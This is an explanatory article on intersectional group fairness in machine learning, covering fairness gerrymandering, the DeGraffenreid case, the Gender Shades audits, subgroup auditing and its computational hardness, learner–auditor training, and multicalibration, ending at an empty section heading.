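# Group Fairness Across Many Intersecting Subgroups: Definitions, Guarantees and the Choice of Subgroups

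## Why fairness on single attributes is not enough

Group fairness requirements apply to statistical models that sort or score people, such as loan applicants, defendants awaiting trial or job candidates. Each requires some statistic, such as the share of people the model accepts, to be about equal across groups. These are usually marginal groups, which consist of everyone who shares one value of one attribute, such as all women or all Black people. A model can meet the requirement for both sex and race and still disadvantage an intersectional subgroup, meaning people who share values of two or more attributes, such as Black women. Since the late 2010s, researchers have proposed definitions that cover many overlapping subgroups at once, but they disagree about which subgroups should count.

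### Three ways to compare groups

Statistical parity requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups. If a bank's model approves 40 of 100 men and 80 of 200 women, both rates are 40% and parity holds. Parity does not depend on who would have repaid, so it would still hold if the bank chose the 40 men carefully and the 80 women at random.

Error-rate parity compares how often a model makes mistakes in each group. A common version uses the false positive rate, which is the share of people with a negative true label whom the model labels positive. For example, a model that predicts rearrest might flag 10 of the 50 men who are never rearrested and 4 of the 20 women who are never rearrested. Both rates are 20%, so men and women who are never rearrested are equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

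Scores are calibrated if, among people given score v, a fraction v have the outcome. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) gives the example of ten people, six of whom turn out positive, so the right score for them is 0.6. Suppose ten men and ten women all get 0.6, and the outcome occurs for four of the men and eight of the women. The score is calibrated over all twenty people but not within either sex, because it is too high for the men and too low for the women.

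Most definitions of this kind share one form, which Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, write as

|m(G) − m(·)| < ε for every group G.

Here m(G) is the model's performance on group G (accuracy, false positive rate or another metric the auditor chooses), m(·) is its performance on the whole dataset, and ε is a small tolerance. The formula does not specify which groups to compare. Most early work defined them by one attribute at a time.

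### Passing on each attribute, failing on each combination

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the standard example of what a short list can miss. Imagine 400 people, 100 each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a classifier that accepts exactly the Black men and the white women. The acceptance rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
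|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can appear fair on race and on gender separately while treating their intersections very differently. For example, it might accept all Black men and white women but no Black women or white men. If the four groups are equal in size, the acceptance rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, so an audit of either attribute alone finds no disparity. Yet the violation of statistical parity across the four intersections is as large as it can be. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor a party.

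Other measures have the same problem. If half of each subgroup has a negative true label, the false positive rate is 50% on every marginal group, but 100% for Black men and white women and zero for Black women and white men. For calibration, suppose a model gives everyone a score of 0.5, and the outcome occurs for all Black men and white women and for nobody else. The score is perfectly calibrated on men, women, Black people and white people, but it is off by 0.5 for every person.

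Ordinary training can produce a classifier that is roughly fair on each protected attribute separately but unfair to a subgroup defined by a combination of them. Kearns and colleagues trained a model on a communities and crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, requiring roughly equal false positive rates across the 36 groups that those attributes define one at a time. They then searched subgroups defined by weighted combinations of the attributes and found one on which the model substantially violated the requirement.

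### The same problem in court

American employment lawyers had encountered this problem decades earlier. Five Black women sued General Motors under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination in employment. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the company's St. Louis plant had employed only one Black woman before 1970, a janitor. It hired 6 Black women for hourly production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973, which brought the total to 155 of about 8,500 employees. In January 1974, during a recession, the company cut about 2,200 jobs on the rule of last hired, first fired. The cuts applied to workers hired after May 1968, so every Black woman in production lost her job.

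In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled that the Black women suing the company could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination but could not combine the two. The judge feared creating new protected classes governed only by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The sex claim failed partly because the company had hired women before 1964, but Crenshaw's *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) points out that those women were white. The comparison by sex therefore passed because of women who were not plaintiffs. The case is still not a pure instance of gerrymandering, where every single-attribute check passes, because the judge thought the race claim was viable and wanted it joined to another suit against the company.

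On appeal, the Eighth Circuit did not adopt all of the trial judge's reasoning in that ruling. It upheld part of the outcome on other grounds, after two new Supreme Court opinions, and reversed the rest. In 1980 another appeals court held in *Jefferies* that Title VII does protect Black women. Crenshaw acknowledges this, but her complaint, which gave the field the word intersectionality, is broader than one ruling. She argues that a "single-axis framework" protects Black women only as far as their experience matches that of white women or of Black men. She also notes that white men who sue for reverse discrimination combine claims of race and sex discrimination too, and that she had found no court that rejected such a case for that reason.

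A second case in her article, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, shows how hard it can be to prove discrimination against a small subgroup even when a court considers that subgroup separately. The court would not let Moore, a Black woman, represent all women at the company, so she had to prove discrimination using figures on Black women alone. There were so few Black women that two more promotions would have brought their number among supervisors up to the expected level, and the court refused to infer discrimination from a shortfall of two.

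### Gender Shades and the audits after it

Crenshaw held that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". The best-known measurement in the field found something of that shape in software. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that label a photographed face as male or female. Two existing sets of test photographs were 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned, so they assembled a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin type, and the study counted the upper three grades as darker. In the spring of 2017 the programs misclassified these shares of faces:

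| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker-skinned | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter-skinned | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Unlike the invented classifier above, these programs already looked bad on single attributes, but the marginal rates did not show where the errors were concentrated. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% on darker-skinned people, which averages 0.7% for the men and 34.5% for the women. Darker women made up 21.3% of the photographs but between 61% and 72% of the errors, depending on the program. Their error rates were also higher than the separate gaps for skin tone and gender would predict. Microsoft's error rate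 for lighter men, plus the gap between darker and lighter men and the gap between lighter women and lighter men, comes to 7.7%, but its actual rate for darker women was 20.8%. The same sum gives 5.9% for Face++ and 18.8% for IBM, whose actual rates were 34.5% and 34.7%.

Worse photographs from the African parliaments could also explain the disparity, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, where image quality was good and skin types varied most. Darker women again fared worst, with error rates from 23.8% to 36.0%. This is decent evidence that photograph quality does not explain the whole disparity, though the South African set included only about 27 lighter women, too few to say much about them. The study does not establish that skin tone itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that facial geometry or styles of gender presentation, rare in the training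 data and correlated with darker skin, may have contributed.

Publishing the numbers seems to have had an effect. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018. All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions, and their error rates on darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates on darker women of 31.37% and 22.50%. There was no control group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway, but the contrast between named and unnamed companies suggests that the first audit contributed.

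Those figures are no longer current, and they concern guessing a person's sex rather than recognising who the person is, but the same pattern has appeared in recognition. In December 2025 the British government published a test by the National Physical Laboratory (2025) of the face-search algorithm that police used on the Police National Database. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports that, at a lower search setting, the algorithm returned false matches for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects who were not in the database. An audit by race would have caught those gaps but missed the difference between Black men, at 0.4%, and Black women, at 9.9%, roughly 250 times the white rate. The Home Office has since bought a replacement with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report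 in the AI Incident Database, though how reassuring that is depends on how many Black women the new test included. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that demographic gaps remain in the latest US government tests of software that decides whether two photographs show the same person.

### How quickly the subgroups multiply

Two yes-or-no attributes give only four intersections, which are easy to check, but the Missouri judge who worried about permutation and combination was right that the number grows quickly. With n such attributes, there are 2ⁿ subgroups that specify every attribute: 8 for three attributes, 1,024 for ten and more than 260,000 for eighteen. A subgroup may also leave an attribute open, as "Black women" leaves age open. Each attribute then has three settings (yes, no or either), which gives 3ⁿ subgroups,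 including the whole population.

Real attributes often take more than two values. Himmelreich and colleagues give a plausible list for a fairness audit in Europe, with three binary attributes (such as whether a person is non-white), three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. These combine into 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 subgroups. They think the true number may be higher, since Europe has more than nine ethnic groups and the list omits age, which the law also protects. An audit sample of 10,000 people, spread evenly, would put fewer than four in each subgroup, and there is disagreement about how to judge a model on so few people.

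### Why no definition can cover every set of people

Kearns and colleagues explain why fairness cannot hold on every possible subgroup. A classifier that is right about 950 people out of 1,000 has an error rate of 5% overall, but 100% on the set of 50 people it gets wrong. Every imperfect classifier fails in this way. Statistical parity fails even for a classifier that makes no mistakes, provided it accepts some people and rejects others, because its acceptance rate is 100% on the set of people it accepts. Calibration fails too. If ten people correctly get a score of 0.6, the six for whom the outcome occurs are a set on which the score should have been 1.

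In each case somebody draws the set after seeing the results. Kearns and colleagues liken this to overfitting, the error of fitting a rule to the accidents of one dataset. Allowing only sets that a rule over people's recorded attributes can pick out is not enough, because the rules themselves also need a limit. If no two people in the data share the same combination of birth date, postcode and occupation, a long enough rule can list the 50 misclassified people one by one.

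The guarantees above apply to group averages, which raises the question of whether one could drop groups and make a guarantee to each person instead. Suppose a lender approves half of all Black women and half of everyone else. Parity holds even if the lender tossed a coin for each of the women or turned down the better-qualified half of them, so no individual Black woman can conclude from parity that the model treated her properly. Calibration has the same gap. If five people have a true risk of 0.9 and five have a true risk of 0.3, a score of 0.6 for all ten is right on average but wrong for each of them.

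Kearns and colleagues discuss two definitions of individual fairness, which constrain how a model treats each person. Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a model should treat similar people similarly, which requires someone to supply a measure of how similar any two people are for the task at hand. Joseph and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a model should never favour a less qualified person over a more qualified one. For yes-or-no decisions, this means equal false positive rates across groups of one, with each rate taken over the model's own random choices. Achieving this required them to assume a particular structure in how true qualifications arise. Group definitions need no such assumptions, because an auditor can check them by counting. Definitions over many subgroups lie between individual and group fairness. Narrower subgroups leave less room for good treatment of some members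 to offset bad treatment of others, but even for the smallest subgroup, the guarantee applies only to the average.

So someone has to choose a subgroup collection, the set of subgroups over which the definition must hold. Gohar and Cheng, drawing on an argument by Kong, warn that a definition which leaves out subgroups because they are awkward to compute can allow the same gerrymandering it was meant to stop. Kearns and colleagues would include every subgroup that a sufficiently simple rule can describe. Others would include only the intersections of attributes already recognised in law and social history. Still others would search widely and use a statistical test to decide which disparities to report. Some critics think equal rates are the wrong requirement for any collection.

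## Equal rates on every subgroup that a simple rule can describe

Kearns and colleagues start from the premise that nobody can list in advance the subgroups a model will harm. The women who sued General Motors complained about a combination of attributes that no statute named, and an auditor who works from a fixed list will miss the next such combination. In their approach, the auditor instead names the protected attributes and chooses a class of simple rules over them before looking at any decisions. The auditor then requires roughly equal rates on every group that a rule in the class describes.

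The two most important classes of rule here are conjunctions and linear threshold rules. A conjunction requires several attribute values at once, as in "Black, female and over 40". A linear threshold rule gives each attribute a weight, adds up the weighted values and includes everyone whose total reaches a cutoff. It can reproduce any conjunction of yes-or-no attributes (one point for being Black, one for being a woman, and a cutoff of two), and it can also use quantities such as age or income directly. Kearns and colleagues cite a ProPublica investigation which found that Facebook's hate speech policy protected any group definable as a conjunction of protected attributes, so it covered Black women as a group without listing them separately.

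For each person, the auditor needs only the protected attributes, the model's decision and, for error rates, the true label. The model's other inputs, which may be a credit company's private data, can stay hidden. However, the protection covers only subgroups that the recorded attributes can describe. If the data omit disability, a rule can pick out disabled applicants only as well as the other recorded attributes predict disability.

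### Share times disparity

A model satisfies statistical parity subgroup fairness with tolerance γ (gamma) if, for every subgroup g in the collection,

share of g × |overall acceptance rate − acceptance rate in g| ≤ γ.

The left side is the subgroup's weighted disparity. False positive subgroup fairness has the same form, but it uses false positive rates instead of acceptance rates, and the share is the fraction of the whole population that belongs to g and has a negative true label.

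For the classifier that accepts exactly the Black men and the white women, statistical parity gives:

| Subgroup | Share | Acceptance rate | Disparity | Weighted disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Black people | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Black women | 0.25 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Black men | 0.25 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Black men and white women together | 0.50 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

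So the classifier fails at any tolerance below 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. If half of each subgroup has a negative label, the false positive version gives half that, 0.0625. The last row shows that the audit's result depends on the class of rules. The worst set consists of everyone the classifier accepts, but neither a conjunction nor a linear threshold rule over race and sex can describe it. An auditor using either class with a tolerance of 0.15 would pass this classifier, which rejects every Black woman.

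Multiplying by the share, known as size weighting, makes the requirement much looser for small subgroups. With γ = 0.01, the acceptance rate of a subgroup with half the population may differ from the overall rate by 2 percentage points. A subgroup with a tenth of the population may differ by 10 points, and one with less than a hundredth may differ by any amount. Kearns and colleagues say that estimation requires size weighting, and Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, call it a concession to the statistics of small groups. Critics object on moral grounds that it gives the smallest minorities the least protection.

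The statistical reason for weighting by subgroup size is that an auditor can estimate the weighted disparity from the full sample. It is the difference between the fraction of the whole population that belongs to the subgroup and is accepted, and the fraction expected if membership and acceptance were unrelated. The unweighted disparity divides this difference by the subgroup's share of the population. In a subgroup of six people, one decision changes the acceptance rate by about 17 percentage points.

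### How much data the guarantee needs

An auditor who checks millions of subgroups on one sample will find some that look bad by chance. Kearns and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting the VC dimension of the class of rules, which is the size of the largest set of people that the rules can divide in every possible way. For linear threshold rules over d attributes, the VC dimension is d + 1.

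Their theorem covers every classifier h in a class H and every subgroup g in a collection G at once. With m randomly drawn records, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured weighted disparity differs from the true one by at most about

√( ((VC(H) + VC(G)) × log m + log(1/δ)) / m ).

Keeping the error to at most ε requires roughly (VC(H) + VC(G))/ε² records, ignoring constants and logarithms, so halving the error takes four times the data. VC(H), the VC dimension of the classifiers, matters because training uses the same records to choose a classifier. For an auditor who checks one fixed model on fresh data, only VC(G), the VC dimension of the subgroup collection, matters.

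The best argument for this approach is that the amount of data it needs grows far more slowly than the number of subgroups. Going from 10 to 20 yes-or-no attributes raises the number of full intersections from about a thousand to about a million, but only about doubles the data required. The amount can still be large. By the formula, auditing a fixed model for linear threshold rules over 18 attributes, with an error of 0.01, would need about 190,000 records. This is a rough figure, because bounds of this type usually overstate the data needed. The guarantee also covers only the weighted disparity, so estimates of a tiny subgroup's acceptance rate may still be inaccurate.

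### Why finding the worst subgroup amounts to learning

Checking one subgroup requires only counting, but finding the worst among millions requires a search. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to a problem called weak agnostic learning, in which an algorithm receives examples with yes-or-no labels. If some rule in a given class predicts those labels better than a coin toss, the algorithm must find a rule that also does, though perhaps by a smaller margin. "Agnostic" means that no rule has to fit the labels perfectly.

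To turn an audit into a learning problem, treat the model's decisions as the labels and try to predict them from the protected attributes alone. Suppose the model accepts half of all applicants, and a subgroup with share α of the population has an acceptance rate of 0.5 + β. Predict "accepted" for its members and "rejected" for everyone else. The prediction is right for a fraction 0.5 + β of the members. Since the overall rate is one half, the acceptance rate among everyone else must be below one half, so "rejected" is right for most of them too. Averaged over the population, the accuracy comes to

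0.5 + 2αβ.

Here αβ is the weighted disparity, so a subgroup with any disparity helps to predict the decisions. In the example above, the rule that predicts "accepted" for Black men and "rejected" for everyone else is wrong only about white women, so its accuracy is 75%, which matches 0.5 + 2 × 0.125. If the subgroup's acceptance rate is below one half, the same argument works with the predictions swapped.

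Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions with more than 50% accuracy must pick out people with an unusual acceptance rate, and their weighted disparity is half of the accuracy above 50%. Anyone who can learn rules from a class can therefore audit over that class, and vice versa. For false positive rates, the auditor does the same using only people with negative labels.

However, computer scientists had already shown that agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case, even for very simple rules. Kearns and colleagues rely on a 2012 proof by Feldman and colleagues that finding a linear threshold rule that predicts 51% of the labels is NP-hard, even when a single conjunction predicts, say, 99% of them. This means that no algorithm can find such a rule efficiently on every dataset unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. For auditing, it means that the worst conjunction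 could have a weighted disparity of about 0.245, close to the maximum of 0.25, and an efficient auditor could still not be sure of finding any subgroup with a weighted disparity above about 0.005.

Auditing can still be feasible in practice, because hardness results of this type concern the worst possible data and a growing number of attributes. With 18 yes-or-no attributes there are about 387 million conjunctions, which a computer can check one by one, but with 40 there are about 12 quintillion, which is too many. Kearns and colleagues also see reason for hope in the equivalence between auditing and learning. Regression, boosting and neural networks routinely learn from data without any guarantee that they will, and because the equivalence holds for each dataset, a method that learns well on a dataset can also audit well on it.

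### What a guarantee costs on well-behaved data

A bad search can pass an unfair model, so it helps to know when an efficient search is sure to succeed. Hsu and colleagues studied standard Gaussian data, in which the attributes are independent and each follows a bell curve. Some learning algorithms have guarantees on such data, but the original reduction did not extend those guarantees to auditing. The reduction needs only a weak learner, and the usual way to strengthen a weak learner is to reweight the examples, after which the data are no longer Gaussian.

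They got around this by fixing the subgroup's size. Among subgroups of equal size, the disparity changes linearly with the share of people for whom membership matches the model's decision, so the best-fitting rule of that size picks out the worst subgroup of that size. This holds whatever the model's overall acceptance rate, so no reweighting is needed. The auditor divides the range of possible sizes into steps and finds the best-fitting linear threshold rule at each step. The auditor then repeats the search with the decisions reversed, to catch disparities in the other direction, and keeps the worst subgroup found.

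The procedure still needs a learning algorithm that is accurate at each subgroup size, and Hsu and colleagues had such an algorithm for only one size. It handles linear threshold rules whose boundary passes through the average of the data, so every subgroup contains exactly half the population. For any fixed error ε, the running time is polynomial in the number of attributes, but the exponent grows steeply as ε shrinks. One step uses statistics of the data up to a degree of order 1/ε⁴, or about ten thousand for an error of 0.1. The result proves that a guarantee is possible, but auditors could hardly use the algorithm in practice.

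For subgroups of other sizes, Hsu and colleagues showed that no efficient auditor can provide the guarantee if a standard assumption in cryptography holds. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can solve Learning With Errors, the problem of distinguishing random labels from labels slightly biased by a secret vector. They converted these labels into accept and reject decisions. Random labels produce a model that is fair to every linear threshold subgroup, while biased labels produce one that is slightly unfair to some subgroup. An efficient auditor that could tell these models apart would break the assumption, even if it only reported that an unfair subgroup exists without naming it.

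Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, have since extended this to the half-population subgroups. They rule out an efficient audit whose error shrinks slightly faster than 1/√(log d) as the number of attributes d grows. This does not contradict the earlier algorithm, which allows a fixed error. When the worst disparity is small, an efficient audit also cannot guarantee finding a subgroup with at least a fixed fraction of that disparity, however small the fraction.

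Neither the positive nor the negative results fit a typical audit well. Sex and race are categories and do not follow bell curves, and auditors are not usually concerned with a subgroup that makes up exactly half the population. Hsu and colleagues regard conjunctions as more natural for auditing. They suggest that conjunctions may allow better guarantees on well-behaved data because they are less expressive, but they leave the question open.

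### Regression against exact search

In practice, Kearns and colleagues replace the learning oracle, the assumed subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule in a class, with linear regression. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, checked how much this substitute misses. They used mixed-integer optimization, in which a solver handles both yes-or-no and continuous variables and can, given enough time, prove that its answer is the best possible. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) sets out the version for conjunctions. One variable for each attribute value indicates whether the conjunction includes it, and one for each person indicates whether that person belongs to the subgroup. A constraint sets the minimum subgroup size.

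That version maximises a different quantity, the gap between a subgroup's share of the accepted and its share of the rejected. Němeček and colleagues proved that this gap equals the weighted disparity divided by the product of the model's acceptance and rejection rates. In the running example, Black men are half of the accepted and none of the rejected, so the gap is 0.5, which equals 0.125/(0.5 × 0.5). The divisor is the same for every subgroup, so the same subgroup is worst by both measures.

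On five datasets from the US Census, with samples of 50,000 people, the solver consistently found linear threshold subgroups with notably larger weighted disparities than the regression method did, even when stopped after five minutes. The solver had an advantage because it started from the regression method's answer or from a logistic regression, but the results still show that the regression method can classify a model as fair when an unfair subgroup exists.

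Exact solvers can also be wrong. Hsu and colleagues warn that commercial solvers get some of their speed from rounding and from shortcuts that can make them wrongly report that no solution exists. Anyone can confirm a reported subgroup by counting, whatever method found it, but trusting a report that no unfair subgroup exists requires trusting the search that produced it.

### Training as a game between a Learner and an Auditor

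Fixing a model's unfairness to one subgroup may increase the errors on another, so Kearns and colleagues train for all subgroups together. They look for the most accurate model whose weighted disparity in false positive rates is at most γ on every subgroup. The model may be randomized, drawing one of several classifiers at random for each decision. A solution always exists, because a classifier that gives everyone the same label has no disparity.

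The first step is to write the problem as a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Averaging over classifiers makes the problem linear. Even if there are infinitely many classifiers and subgroups, they can label a fixed dataset of n people in only finitely many ways, at most on the order of n raised to the VC dimension. The program has one variable for each labelling the classifiers can produce and constraints for each labelling the subgroups can produce.

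The program is far too large to write out, so they turn it into a zero-sum game. The Learner picks a classifier. The Auditor picks a subgroup and a direction (too many or too few false positives), or passes. If the Auditor picks a subgroup, the Learner pays

error rate + C × (signed weighted disparity − γ),

where C sets the size of the penalty. If the Auditor passes, the Learner pays only the error rate. With C = 10, exceeding the tolerance by 0.01 costs as much as 10 extra percentage points of error. At an equilibrium neither player can gain by changing strategy, and the Learner's mixture of classifiers then approximately solves the original problem.

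Each player's best reply solves a cost-sensitive classification problem, which means finding the rule with the lowest total cost when each record has its own cost for each label. The Auditor's labels indicate whether a person is in the subgroup. Suppose the Auditor is searching for a subgroup with too many false positives. Including a person whose true label is negative changes its payoff by the probability that the current model flags that person minus the overall false positive rate, all divided by n. Including a person whose true label is positive adds nothing. These amounts sum to the subgroup's weighted disparity, so the best reply is the subgroup where that disparity is largest. The Learner's costs start from ordinary classification error, and wrongly flagging members of a subgroup costs more if the Auditor has penalised that subgroup for too many false positives.

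If each player only makes the best reply to the other's last move, play may cycle without settling. In the version with a proof, the Learner therefore uses Follow the Perturbed Leader, which adds random noise to the costs accumulated so far and picks the classifier with the lowest total. Over many rounds, the Learner's average loss approaches that of the best single classifier in hindsight. The Auditor replies to a sample of the Learner's classifiers each round, and a classical theorem then implies that the two players' average strategies approach an equilibrium. The final model has an error within 2ν of the optimum and exceeds the tolerance by at most (1 + 2ν)/C, where ν is the accuracy to which the players have solved the game.

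The number of rounds is polynomial but can be very large. For 1,994 records, ν = 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, the algorithm's formula gives about 105 million rounds, each with many calls to a learning oracle. The proof also assumes that this oracle solves its problem exactly, which the hardness results rule out in general.

Kearns and colleagues therefore ran a simpler version in which both players use fictitious play, each giving the best reply to the average of the other's past plays. This takes one oracle call per player per round and no random noise, but it is only guaranteed to converge eventually. When they published, researchers expected fast convergence. Samuel Karlin had conjectured in 1959 that the distance to equilibrium shrinks like 1/√t after t rounds. Daskalakis and Pan had already disproved a strong form of this conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture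 for Fictitious Play* (2014), but their example depended on an adversary who chose among tied best replies.

The weaker form of Karlin's conjecture is also false. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) constructs a game with ten actions per player and no ties after the first step, in which the distance shrinks only like 1/t^(1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) proves that a rate of 1/t^(1/k) is possible for every whole number k from 2 upwards. With 76 actions per player, the rate can be as slow as 1/t^(1/8), so halving the distance takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many under Karlin's conjecture. These games were specially built, and a fairness problem may not behave like them. But fast convergence can no longer be assumed in general, so anyone who uses the simpler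 algorithm has to check convergence on their own data.

### What fairness cost on Communities and Crime

Kearns and colleagues did check it on the Communities and Crime dataset, which has 1,994 records with 122 features each. Each record describes an American community, and the positive label marks the 30% of communities with the most violent crime. A subgroup is therefore a set of communities, and a false positive is a community wrongly labelled as high-crime. Most of the 18 protected attributes concern race, such as the percentage of Black residents, the average income of each racial group and the racial make-up of the police. The Learner used linear threshold rules over all 122 features, and the Auditor used them over the 18 protected attributes. The researchers used regression in place of both oracles.

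They ran the game for tolerances from 0 to 0.029. Error and unfairness fluctuated widely at first, had mostly levelled off by 50,000 rounds, and in most runs had approximately converged by 100,000. The measured unfairness usually settled close to the chosen tolerance, which is better than the theorem guarantees. With C set to 10, as in these runs, the theorem allows unfairness to exceed the tolerance by 0.1, more than three times the largest tolerance they tried.

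The best combinations of error and unfairness from all runs form a fairly smooth trade-off curve. It runs from an error of about 0.12 with an unfairness of 0.025 to an error of about 0.21 with no measured unfairness. Labelling every community low-crime would also be perfectly fair, with an error of about 0.30. So removing all measured unfairness lost about half of the model's gain in accuracy over that trivial rule, which means roughly 180 more misclassified communities. Kearns and colleagues leave the choice of a point on the curve to the people responsible for the application.

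An unfairness of 0.025 is harder to interpret because the measure is weighted by subgroup size. About 70% of the communities have a negative label. For a subgroup containing half of these negative communities, 0.025 corresponds to a gap of about 7 percentage points in the false positive rate. For one containing a tenth of them, the gap is about 36 points. "No measured unfairness" means that the regression method found none, which is a weaker result than if an exact search had found none.

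A bigger limitation is that all these results are in-sample. Kearns and colleagues trained and measured on the same 1,994 records, which they treated as the whole population to study the algorithm itself. Their sample-size theorem gives only a weak guarantee for new data. The VC dimensions of the two classes sum to 142, and with 1,994 records the rough formula allows an error of about 0.27, more than ten times the largest unfairness on the curve. The true error may be much smaller, but the experiment does not measure it. They also tested the algorithm on four datasets in a 2019 follow-up study.

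Němeček and colleagues offer some evidence on unseen data, using their solver for training as well as auditing. The solver finds an accurate linear classifier, searches for a subgroup that violates the tolerance, adds that subgroup as a constraint and solves again. On the five census datasets, training needed at most 47 subgroup constraints, even though one dataset has 56 million possible conjunctions. They trained on 10,000 people at a time and tested on another 10,000. The tolerance was 0.01 on four datasets and 0.005 on the fifth, where an ordinary model already met 0.01. Accuracy fell modestly. When they trained and tested on conjunctions, the unfairness on new data was slightly above the tolerance, but mostly less than 1.5 times the tolerance.

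## Accurate scores on every subgroup in a large collection

On the Communities and Crime dataset, equalizing false positive rates substantially reduced accuracy. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) independently proposed a requirement for scores, rather than yes-or-no decisions, that can be met with almost no loss of accuracy. A score of 0.3 should mean a 30% chance of the outcome in every subgroup that a simple rule can identify, such as all women, Black women or Black women over 40.

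Hébert-Johnson and colleagues want to prevent a harm that arises while an algorithm learns from data. If few people in one community repay their mortgages, a lender's algorithm may focus on more profitable groups and give everyone in that community the same low score. If the score equals the community's average repayment rate, it is calibrated on the community, but it doesn't distinguish the members who would repay. If a rule based on the recorded data can identify those members, requiring calibration on them too forces their scores up. The rule may use any recorded data, so the subgroups can be defined by much more than protected attributes. They suggest subgroups defined by conjunctions of four attributes or by small decision trees.

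### Right on average or right at every score

The weaker version of the requirement is multiaccuracy. For every subgroup S in the collection,

|average score in S − average true probability in S| ≤ α,

where α is a small tolerance. Multicalibration applies the same test at each score separately. For every subgroup S and every score v,

|v − average true probability among members of S with score v| ≤ α.

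The exact definition exempts a fraction α of each subgroup from the test, because some scores will be shared by too few members to check. It also covers only subgroups that make up at least a share γ of the population.

A model can be calibrated overall and multiaccurate on both sexes without being multicalibrated. Suppose half of the women and half of the men get a score of 0.2, the rest get 0.8, and the outcome occurs at these rates:

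| | Scored 0.2 | Scored 0.8 | Average score | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30% | 70% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Men | 10% | 90% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Everyone | 20% | 80% | 0.5 | 50% |

Scores can be right on average for each sex, and each score can be right for the two sexes together, yet the same score can still be wrong for women and men separately. For example, among people scored 0.2, 30% of women and 10% of men might have the outcome. Multicalibration rules this out because it requires each score to be accurate within each sex.

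### Why accuracy and this requirement agree

A model that outputs the true probabilities is multicalibrated on every collection of subgroups, but it can fail parity. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who predicts, a year ahead, the chance of rain on each of ten days in two cities. The forecast is 0.8 for every day in city A and 0.2 for every day in city B, and it then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The scores were as good as anyone could ask, but someone who expects rain whenever the score exceeds one half will expect it every day in A and never in B, so the false positive rate is 100% in A and zero in B.

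Equalising those rates would increase the forecaster's errors from 4 days in 20 to an average of 10. Nothing known a year ahead distinguishes the wet days from the dry ones within a city, so the only way to equalise the rates is to announce rain equally often in both cities. The average is 10 errors whatever that frequency is.

Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A genetic testing company that lowered Ashkenazi customers' risk scores to equalise error rates would mislead them about a real risk. A score based on ancestry alone would also serve them badly, because it would miss differences in risk among them. Multicalibration requires the company to look for such differences within each population, even if Ashkenazi customers end up with more false positives.

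Accurate subgroup scores are useful only if the outcomes in the data are the right thing to predict. If a community repays fewer loans because past discrimination lowered its wages, an accurate score perpetuates that disadvantage. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept this, and say that deliberate correction in a group's favour may then be justified. The data may also contain too little information about individuals. If the only recorded attribute is membership of the community, the best available score for every member is the community average, which doesn't distinguish qualified members from the rest.

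### Correcting scores one subgroup at a time

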